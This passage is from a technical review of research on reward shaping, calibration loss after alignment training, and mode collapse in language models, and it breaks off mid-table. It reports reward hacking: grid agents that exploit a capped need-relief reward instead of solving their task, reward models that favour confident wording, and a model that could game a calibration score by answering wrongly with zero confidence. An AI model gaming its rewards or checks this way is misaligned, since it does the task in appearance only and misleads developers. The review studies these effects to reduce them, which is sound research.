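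Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) limit the reward at both ends in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses σ(r − r_ref), where r is the reward of the new response and r_ref is the reward of a response from the starting model. This is the probability, under the reward model, that the new response is better. They trained Gemma2-2B for one epoch with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and measured the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.

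| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the mean, so they can rise with the rewards. In a separate test, fixed ceilings on the reward reduced over-optimisation, and lower ceilings worked better.

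Fu and colleagues attribute PAR's success to its effect on the critic, a second network in PPO that predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are large. In support of this, PAR made less difference under GRPO, which has no critic. A nearby finite target cannot explain the success, because the KL penalty in these runs was 0.005, so a reward between 0 and 1 still allows an optimal gap of 200 nats.

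The effect also varied between models. On a dialogue dataset, training with the raw reward eventually drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero, while training with PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint. Its main benefit, much like that of squared loss in preference training, was a longer period in which developers could safely stop training. The reward curve also flattened during this period, which gave them a usable signal to stop.

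Agents can learn to exploit a reward even when it is strictly capped. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) used PPO to train small agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in a simulated grid. The agents earned a task reward and a second reward, capped at 0.75 per episode, for relieving simulated needs. They solved the task in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when an extra action let them reset these needs directly.

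Solving the task was still the better strategy, because in every sampled layout an agent that solved it with one or two resets could get a reward of at least 1.46, while one that failed could get at most 0.75. The cap had removed the incentive to abandon the task, but PPO did not find the better strategy. A penalty of 0.1 per reset restored success in every run. The result comes from small agents in simple puzzles, so it does not establish how often language models would fail in this way.

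### Holding the average reward at a threshold

A developer can also control the average reward instead of limiting individual rewards. If a single two-option question gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, holding the average at 0.9 keeps the probability of the right answer at 90%, which is a finite margin of 2.20, without a KL penalty. Over many questions, the same average doesn't limit the margin on each one, because a model could also reach 0.9 by being certain and right on 90% of them and certain and wrong on the rest.

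In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested such thresholds by training GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured similarity to a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. They used other measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality. When they maximised either reward alone, measured quality peaked at a certain reward level and then fell. The best combination of levels for the two rewards differed from these separate peaks.

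Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each average reward at its threshold. Training raises a reward's weight when the average is too low and lowers it, below zero if necessary, when the average is too high. This resembles squared loss, which pulls a margin back after it overshoots. A variant whose weights cannot fall below zero resembles hinge loss. With this variant, the intent reward drifted past its threshold, and the results were slightly worse. Both methods outperformed ordinary PPO.

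The size of the target mattered here too, since moving the thresholds up or down by 10% reduced quality. Finding the thresholds took ten training runs and repeated checks against the quality measure, although a later version searched for them within one run. If a developer can check quality that often, early stopping is a serious alternative. Separate thresholds have the advantage of allowing for rewards that stop being useful at different points.

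*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) applies a similar idea to training with several rewards, shifting effort away from those already near their maximum. One of its rewards is 1 for any response up to a chosen length, then falls to 0 at a second limit. Like hinge loss, this reward stays constant once the requirement is met.

### What a cap discards

If the reward model can reliably distinguish excellent responses from good ones, a cap removes useful information. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this part of the range, assuming that the true quality of the reference model's responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1. With β = 0.1, the best 10% of responses then receive 63% of the trained model's probability, so the reward's accuracy on them matters most.

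The table extends their example by capping the reward at 0.9, so that the top 10% of responses tie. It compares the capped reward with one that ranks those responses correctly and one that ranks them in reverse. Each figure is the average true quality at the optimum.

| Reward | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate throughout | 0.900 | 0.990 | 1.00 |
| Top 10% in reverse order | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.90 |
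| Capped at 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.945 | 0.95 |

At β = 0.1, the cap does worse than even the reversed ranking, because it also weakens the general push towards good responses. The model moves less, with a KL divergence of 1.1 nats instead of 1.3. Under stronger optimisation, the cap protects against the reversed ranking but lowers quality when the reward is accurate. Whether a cap helps therefore depends on both the reward's accuracy at the top of its range and how strongly training optimises the reward.

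Zhang and colleagues prefer to make the reward more accurate for the best responses. Their rewards come from rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that another language model checks. They refined the rubrics by asking a model how two very good responses differed. On medical questions, this raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 21.7% to 34.4%. These rewards always lie between 0 and 1, so a bounded reward can still distinguish among the best responses.

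Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, ask which reward between 0 and B would produce the best responses under a KL penalty. If the developer knows the true quality of each response, the best reward is B for responses above a quality threshold and 0 for those below it. The threshold equals the average quality of the resulting model's responses.

For example, suppose the reference model gives 50% to a poor response, 49% to a good one and 1% to an excellent one, with qualities of 0, 1 and 2. If B/β is 1, the threshold is 0.75, so both the good and excellent responses receive the full reward. If B/β is 10, the threshold is 1.99, so only the excellent response receives it. Rewarding good and excellent responses equally is therefore sensible when optimisation is weak, but it sacrifices quality when optimisation is strong.

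They tested a smoothed version of this threshold by steering Qwen3-8B as it generated text, without retraining it. With one steering method, a plain cap lowered the average reward from 3.10 to 2.96, while the smoothed threshold raised it to 3.37. With another, the cap raised the average only from 3.26 to 3.29, while the smoothed threshold raised it to 3.40. The same reward model guided and scored the responses, so the higher scores could reflect over-optimisation. In separate comparisons, GPT-4 rated the threshold method's responses at least as good as those from ordinary steering about 67% of the time.

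A developer can also lower the reward only where it is likely to be wrong. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly choose the response that the reward model scores highest, then train the reward model to lower that score while still fitting the human preferences. Using this reward model to select the best of several summaries raised the win rate against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning with this reward also worked well without a KL penalty, even though the model moved far from the reference. Moving far from the reference model is therefore not harmful in itself if the reward remains reliable there.

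## Overconfidence after alignment training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave the first prominent evidence that alignment training can damage calibration. The base model was well calibrated. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made its probabilities less reliable, even though post-training improved its factuality.

Few developers have published such measurements since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in the public reports for nine later models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most current evidence therefore comes from outside researchers who test open models, which are weaker than the best commercial ones.

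### Calibration before and after post-training

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six tuned open models with their base versions on MMLU. It also tests the tuned models with and without the chat template, the formatting that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives ECE in percentage points, calculated from the probabilities of all four answer letters.

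| Model | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

On average, post-training added 13.1 points and the chat template another 2.7, while accuracy rose by 3.7 and 1.1 points respectively. The smaller model in each family ended up worse calibrated.

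Stated confidence was poorly calibrated even in some base models. When researchers asked Qwen3 30B to state its confidence as a percentage, the ECE was 40.4 for the base model and 67.6 for the tuned model in chat format. These figures are so high partly because the test asked about every option, including the three wrong ones. A model that gave 90% to all four options would have an ECE of 65.

The tuned models had been through several training stages, so the comparison does not show which stage worsened calibration. The developers of OLMo 2 released a checkpoint after each stage. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested these checkpoints on TriviaQA, a set of free-form factual questions. The table gives ECE in points.

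| Measure of confidence | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After RL with verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 16.3 | 19.6 | 21.2 |
| Stated confidence | 30.0 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| Agreement in meaning across samples | 25.8 | 19.7 | 19.1 |

The later stages made token probabilities less reliable but improved the other two measures, so whether DPO "causes overconfidence" depends on which measure of confidence is used. Even for token probabilities, DPO added only 3.3 points to an error that was already 16.3. When Tan and colleagues had the base model score the final model's answers, the ECE was 2.7, which suggests that supervised fine-tuning caused much of the error. The average token probability can also rise simply because a tuned model writes more predictable phrases around the answer. Each stage changed both the data and the loss, so these results cannot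 separate their effects.

For models that reason before answering, it also matters when confidence is measured. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on one set of mathematics problems in three ways: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model supplies a target for each token of the trained model's own attempts. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

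Before reasoning began, the reinforcement-learning model tended to be less confident on problems it went on to solve than on those it didn't. A solved problem had higher confidence than an unsolved one only 32% of the time, compared with 59% for the original model and 64% after distillation. After reasoning, the pattern reversed. Li and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem, kept the most confident 10% and took a majority vote. This raised the reinforcement-learning model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the supervised model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. These tests measure only ranking, so a model could do well on them even if its confidence were always too high.

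### Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions

Xiao and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to explain and repair the problem. They studied four open models that other developers had aligned with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The models' ECE on multiple-choice questions ranged from 14.2% to 20.1%. Because they deliberately chose poorly calibrated models, this range is not typical of aligned models.

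Xiao and colleagues start their explanation with preference collapse, in which preference training makes a model favour a response more strongly than people do. They argue that this carries over to pairs the model has never seen, and then to the answer letters A to D. The model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is correct. The explanation fits their calibration plots, but they did not vary how one-sided the preference labels were or change the preference loss, so their experiments do not test it directly.

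For their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, they trained each aligned model for five epochs on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA (medical entrance-exam questions), using ordinary cross-entropy on the correct answer letter. The table gives ECE in points on new questions from the same sources, then on ARC-Challenge, school science questions that they did not train on.

| Model | Aligned | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge, before → after fine-tuning |
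|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 19.5 | 11.3 | 19.0 | 2.4 | 12.1 → 6.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 8.5 → 3.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 13.3 → 2.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 18.7 | 6.5 | 13.2 → 4.2 |

Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on the familiar sources by 1.4 to 4.0 points. The models kept their conversational quality, with no win rate on Arena-Hard changing by more than 0.6 points.

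Training with cross-entropy on single labels removed most of the overconfidence here, even though this loss has no finite target for a question the model can memorise. It probably worked because the models began with many errors. A model that is 99% confident on every two-option question but right on only 62% of them has an average cross-entropy of 1.76, and lowering every confidence to 62% would reduce that to 0.66. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence while the labels still contradict many of its answers. Once the model has memorised the training questions, training raises its confidence again, so this remedy also depends on stopping in time.

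Xiao and colleagues then ask whether a model must lose accuracy to become well calibrated. They define a target model, the most accurate one that has zero ECE. Models less accurate than this are in a "calibratable" regime, where training can restore calibration without reducing accuracy. More accurate models are in a "non-calibratable" regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable.

To push models into the second regime, they trained them on the questions as well as the answers. This raised accuracy sharply but left the models overconfident. They then added a penalty, with weight λ, for the difference between a model's confidence and its measured accuracy at that confidence level. The results for the Llama model follow.

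| λ | Accuracy | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 8.8 |
| 0.4 | 84.1% | 15.4 |
| 1 | 83.4% | 9.0 |
| 1.8 | 43.7% | 1.8 |
| Penalty only | 24.8% | 0.02 |

The penalty did not produce a smooth trade-off between accuracy and calibration. At the recommended λ = 1, three of the four models lost accuracy with almost no change in ECE. The fourth model, Vicuna, reduced its ECE from 12.2 to 4.7 points, but its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%.

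This is a weakness of the method and not a general limit, because a model can have both high accuracy and a low ECE. Setting the Llama model's confidence in every top answer to its overall accuracy of 89.6% would reduce the ECE to zero without changing any answers.

### One model, three training objectives

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, came closer to isolating the effect of the loss. They trained Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement-learning algorithm), each for 1,600 steps on the same prompts. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label, rescaled over the possible labels. For mathematics and factual questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". The table gives averages over seven test sets. Ranking is the chance that a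 right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 16.3 | 0.81 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 3.4 | 0.88 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 13.5 | 0.81 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 11.7 | 0.79 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, but in their results both methods lowered ECE, and only DPO worsened the ranking. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and was overconfident, so the experiment mainly shows that further GRPO or DPO did not remove its overconfidence.

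A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the error rate was 12.3% and the ECE 12.0 points after GRPO, compared with 10.8% and 10.5 points after DPO. Confidence had stayed near 100%, and ECE fell only because the models made fewer mistakes. After supervised training, the error rate was 10.7%, but the ECE was 1.3 points.

The DPO pairs were constructed without human preference data. The preferred response was the one used in supervised training. For classification and self-evaluation, the rejected response was a randomly chosen wrong label. For mathematics and factual questions, it was an empty string, which teaches the model that giving an answer is better than giving none, but not which answers are wrong.

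The settings for each method help explain the results. Suppose the model answers one kind of question correctly 60% of the time but cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. It is then asked whether each answer is correct, and the reference model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%.

| Objective | Calculation | Best probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | matches the labels | 60% |
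| DPO, β = 0.05 | log(0.6/0.4) / 0.05 = 8.1 nats | 99.97% |
| Correctness reward, KL penalty of 0.001 | (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.001 = 200 nats | almost exactly 100% |

The values of β and the KL penalty come from Xie and colleagues, but the last row simplifies GRPO, which also rescales rewards within each group of samples. All three objectives have finite targets in this example because the labels conflict, but two of the targets are so extreme that in practice they don't limit the model's confidence. The correctness reward favours certainty because a model that always says "Yes" is right 60% of the time, while one that says "Yes" 60% of the time is right only 52% of the time.

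IPO would not automatically do better. At τ = 0.05, its target would be 2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. It would give about 60% only if the developer set τ near 0.25. None of the comparisons in this section, including the one by Xie and colleagues, included IPO or any other squared preference loss, so they do not test whether switching preference training to a bounded-target loss would make a model's factual answers better calibrated.

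The methods also differed in more than their loss formulas. Supervised training and DPO used fixed responses, while GRPO scored the model's own samples. DPO's learning rate was half that of the other two. The test questions came from the same tasks as the training questions, so the model could have learned its accuracy on those tasks during supervised training, but not necessarily its accuracy on others.

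### Reward models, grading and chat format

Overconfidence can also come from what the training signal rewards. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each response and added a confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested gave a higher reward to the high-confidence copy, whether annotators had preferred or rejected the original response.

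They then tested whether this bias affects training. The table gives the ECE of Llama3-8B's stated confidence, in points, when it answered without written reasoning. For the last two columns, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence. The corrected reward model rewards high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones.

| Questions | Before PPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO with confidence prompts | Same, corrected reward model |
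|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 |
| SciQ | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 |
| Object counting | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 |

Ordinary PPO lowered this model's ECE on four of the six sets, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration. Adding confidence prompts made calibration worse on five sets, probably because the biased reward model could now reward confident statements directly. Correcting the reward model then improved calibration on all six. The last two columns differ only in the reward model, so the improvement is good evidence that a preference for confident wording can cause overconfidence by itself. MT-bench scores were 8.00 with ordinary PPO and 8.05 with the corrected reward model.

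The correction used a logistic loss, so it changed which statements earned a higher reward but did not limit how much higher. Calibration errors remained large on hard questions. Without written reasoning, the model solved only about 12% of the GSM8K problems but still claimed to be almost certain of its answers.

Another possible cause is grading that gives no credit for admitting ignorance. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so guessing always beats abstaining. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 point, guessing would beat abstaining only above 50% confidence. With a 9-point penalty, it would do so only above 90%. This explains why training might discourage models from expressing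 doubt, but it does not by itself explain inflated token probabilities on multiple-choice tests, where the model has no option to abstain.

The chat format itself contributes to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares models' confidence in the same answer when it appears as their own reply and when it appears as a user's suggestion. On average, the models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own, by 15.8 points measured by the probability of "True", 18.1 points for stated percentages and 26.8 points for phrases such as "very high". The experiment isolates this bias well because only the source of the answer changed. Developers can avoid the bias by presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence estimate. But it cannot explain most of the harm post-training does to calibration, since tuned models were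 much worse calibrated than base models even without the chat template.

One-sided preference labels are the explanation with the least direct evidence. None of the experiments above included a clean test, which would mean training the same model with the same loss on pairs that have one vote each and on pairs that have many, then measuring its confidence in factual answers.

### Correcting confidence after training

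Temperature scaling works well when a developer has labelled questions like those the model will face. Tan and colleagues found that it reduced the ECE of average token probabilities on TriviaQA from 17.3 to 2.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 21.2 to 2.9 for OLMo 2 7B, and from 34.1 to 9.0 for Qwen2.5 7B. But when they fitted the temperature for Llama on one set of questions and used it on another, ECE was on average 8.9 points higher than on the original set.

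Their own method, BaseCal, needs no labels. The tuned model writes the answer, and the base model's probabilities for the same tokens serve as the confidence. BaseCal reduced ECE by an average of 56% across five question sets and three models. It was nearly as good as temperature scaling on TriviaQA but much worse on some other sets. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it lowered Llama's ECE only from 45.3 to 24.6 points, while temperature scaling with labels reached 4.6. It also requires access to the base model, which most commercial developers do not release.

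One version of BaseCal avoids running the full base model for every answer by training a linear map from the tuned model's last hidden layer to the base model's. It worked almost as well as running the base model, with an average ECE of 18.6 points compared with 16.4. This suggests that post-training leaves much of the information about uncertainty inside the model, even where the output probabilities no longer reflect it.

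Stated confidence can be too miscalibrated for temperature scaling to correct. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an ECE of 62.4 points for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence in one comparison. Temperature scaling reduced this to 35.1 points, while Platt scaling, which fits a constant as well as a scaling factor, reduced it to 0.5.

The difference arises because raising the temperature moves a yes-or-no probability towards 50% but never past it, while the added constant in Platt scaling lets confidence fall below 50%. If a model is right only 15% of the time and always claims high confidence, the best temperature makes every confidence 50%, which leaves an ECE of 35 points. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), supports this explanation. It was 0.251 after temperature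 scaling, close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% always gives.

Developers can also correct overconfidence through further training. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) combines an objective that discourages overconfident distributions with the ordinary task objective, so that the model becomes less confident without getting worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

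### Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues proposed such a method, RLCR, in 2025. *CALIBER* (2026) describes it as an accuracy reward combined with calibration of the confidence that the model states after reasoning. One way to build such a reward is to subtract the squared error between the stated confidence q and the outcome:

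right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

wrong answer: −q²

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best statement is q = p. The Brier score is a proper score for the same reason.

| Stated confidence | Average reward if p = 80% | Average reward if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 80% | 0.64 | −0.16 |
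| 50% | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.09 |

This target is finite, and its size comes from how often the model is right, so developers do not have to choose it. Label smoothing would set the same target in both columns.

Without the accuracy part of the reward, a model could get a perfect calibration score by giving an answer it was sure was wrong and stating 0% confidence. With it, this strategy scores 0, while an honest attempt with probability p of being correct scores p² on average. The choice of proper score also matters. If a logarithmic score replaced the squared error, an honest attempt at p = 30% would average 0.30 − 0.61 = −0.31, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

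Leng and colleagues tested a related reward that is not a proper score. It starts from the reward model's score for the answer alone and adds

2 × (score − recent average score) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

This reward is linear in the stated confidence, so the model maximises it by stating 100% whenever the answer scores above the recent average and 0% whenever it scores below, however small the difference. Training with this reward still reduced Llama3-8B's ECE on CommonsenseQA to 4.6 points, from 17.3 with ordinary PPO. A short training run can improve calibration by moving confidence in the right direction, even if the final target is wrong, but the reward gives no reason to expect good calibration if training continues.

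Even a proper score can reward extreme confidence on training questions that the model sees repeatedly. If the model gives the same answer every time, that answer is always right or always wrong, so the best stated confidence is 100% or 0%. Intermediate values are best only when the model cannot distinguish questions it gets right from those it gets wrong. *CALIBER* also trains a confidence estimate that the model gives before reasoning, and calibrates it over groups of attempts instead of one at a time. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the group-level target can be 60%.

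The reward also applies only to the confidence the model states in its answer. A model can learn to write "60%" after answers that are right 60% of the time. Meanwhile, the accuracy reward can keep pushing the token probabilities of those answers towards 100%. The stated confidence would then be well calibrated, but repeated samples would nearly always give the same answer.

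## Diversity loss and mode collapse after alignment training

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few responses even though many are acceptable. A model that writes the same short story every time has this fault, but one that names the same capital of France in every sample does not. Mode collapse differs from overconfidence, which can be judged against accuracy. There is no comparable standard for how often a story should be set in a hospital, so someone has to decide how varied the stories should be before calling them too uniform.

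Questions of opinion fall in between. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, education and training 20%, a basic income 15%, and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. A model that chooses the minimum wage 99% of the time represents the population badly, even though it has made no factual error.

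### Wording, meaning and viewpoint

A model can express one idea in many ways, so diversity of wording and diversity of meaning need separate measures. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measure diversity of wording by counting distinct word sequences, adjusted for the number that random drawing would produce. For meaning, they convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and average the distances between the embeddings. Their closest measure of diversity of viewpoint is a classifier that judges whether one response contradicts another.

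They also use the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct responses a set effectively contains. Sixteen identical responses score 1 and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. Two responses with a similarity of 0.8 score about 1.4. None of these measures shows which perspectives are missing.

Diversity among responses to one prompt also differs from diversity across prompts. A model might tell the same story about a doctor in every sample but respond very differently to other prompts. Another might vary its answers to each prompt but give them all the same structure. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduced diversity within and across prompts. Later studies have tried to identify which part of training is responsible.

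### A finite optimum can be collapsed

Suppose a share p of people prefers response y to its only rival. Slocum and colleagues show that the best model for DPO, or for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, gives y a probability proportional to

ref(y) × p^(1/β)

With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, a 60/40 preference becomes 0.6¹⁰ to 0.4¹⁰, or about 98/2. Although this target is finite, the model hardly ever gives the response that 40% of people prefer. The table compares this with IPO, whose target gap for the same preference is 0.1/τ.

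| Loss | Gap in nats | Probability of the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.41 | 60% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 4.1 | 98.3% |
| DPO, β = 0.01 | 40.5 | almost exactly 100% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| IPO, τ = 0.01 | 10 | 99.995% |

IPO at τ = 0.01 collapses more than DPO at β = 0.1, even though only IPO limits the gap when all the labels agree. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In the survey on inequality, β = 0.1 would make the minimum wage about 25,000 times as likely as education and training.

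The same arithmetic applies to style. Slocum and colleagues suggest that even when people barely care which of two synonyms a sentence uses, the best model will choose one of them nearly every time. Whether it does depends on β, since a 52/48 preference becomes 69/31 at β = 0.1 but 99.97/0.03 at β = 0.01.

### What a KL penalty preserves

Maximising reward without a KL penalty leads to "distribution collapse" (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, 2022). If the penalty is included and the reference model gives every response a non-zero probability, the optimal policy does too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and describes it as preventing mode collapse, but the theorem only requires probabilities above zero, so it would still hold if a response had a probability of 10⁻⁴³ and was almost never sampled.

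GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, set a stricter standard, which is that all high-reward responses should have a high probability. They compare any two responses at the optimum:

log-odds = log-odds under the reference model + difference in reward / β

If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the higher-reward response becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

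If two answers have equal rewards, the second term is zero and their odds are the same as in the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives 15% to one correct solution, 1% to another and 84% to wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for correctness and β = 0.1, the two solutions rise to 93.7% and 6.2%. Both are about six times as likely as before, and their ratio is still 15 to 1, as it would be for any value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because the less common solution never becomes as likely as the other. However, the objective has not narrowed the choice between correct solutions, since the imbalance was already in the reference model.

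When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which response is more likely at the optimum. In one example, the better response has a reward of 1 and the worse one 0.75, but the reference model makes the worse one 6.7 times as likely. The better response ends up more likely if β is below 0.13, and the worse one does if β is above it.

Another suspect is the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty averages over responses from the trained model, and statisticians call this version "mode-seeking". The reverse arrangement averages over the reference model's responses and has a reputation for covering every mode. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this reputation doesn't carry over to reward maximisation with a flexible model. The optimum in that case is

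β × ref(y) / (Λ − reward(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two equally likely responses with rewards of 1 and 0.9, and β = 0.001, the worse response keeps a probability of 0.5%. That is vastly more than under the usual penalty, but still close to collapse. Equally rewarded responses again keep their original ratio.

Training can also reduce diversity even when the optimum is diverse. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) simulated a model with 300 possible responses, including two groups of 20 correct responses with identical rewards and starting probabilities. With 8 to 32 samples per update, chance differences accumulated until one group dominated, while exact updates kept the two equal. In 900 runs, some with unequal groups, 92% reached a point where one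 group contributed less than one expected sample per update. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates.

Training can reinforce only the solutions it has sampled, which puts rare solutions at a particular disadvantage. In 16 samples, a solution with a 15% probability appears at least once 93% of the time, while one with a 1% probability appears only 15% of the time. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect selection bias.

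Without a KL penalty, even exact updates favour the more common of two equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under gradient flow the log-odds between answers i and j change at the rate

p(i) × a(i) − p(j) × a(j)

where p is an answer's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. If two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 20% and the rest are wrong, both advantages are 0.5 and the log-odds grow at a rate of 0.05. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable. But the advantages shrink as wrong answers disappear, so the drift between equally good answers slows down, and a training run may end long before one of them vanishes.

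### Matching the distribution of preferences

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They note that this can occur even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Collecting more votes per pair would therefore not be enough to prevent it, because the distortion arises when training converts rewards into probabilities.

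Their remedy, preference matching, makes the human preference distribution the target. It replaces the KL penalty with the logarithm of the model's own probability, so that training maximises the average of

r(y) − log new(y)

The best model then gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to many responses, so a 60/40 preference stays 60/40. A KL penalty with β = 1 would give the same result only if the reference model gave every response equal probability. If the reference model gave the majority's choice 10% and the other response 90%, the best model would give the majority's choice 14%.

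The formula gives some probability to every string of characters, including nonsense, so the practical version applies only to responses that look like natural language. Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences. Preference matching lowered the divergence from 2.23 under standard training to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Some reduction is expected because the method targets those preferences, but a substantial mismatch remained.

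A model that matches the distribution of annotators' answers also reproduces their mistakes. If 20% of annotators choose a wrong answer by accident, the model gives that answer 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and that much of this disagreement may be noise. If so, some exaggeration of the majority's preference removes errors, as a majority vote would.

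### Where diversity disappears in training

Karouzos and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on when models lose diversity. They tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, sampling 16 responses per prompt. The developers had trained three lineages from one base model: Think on 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two teacher models, Instruct on a wider range of sources, and RL-Zero directly with reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

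| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
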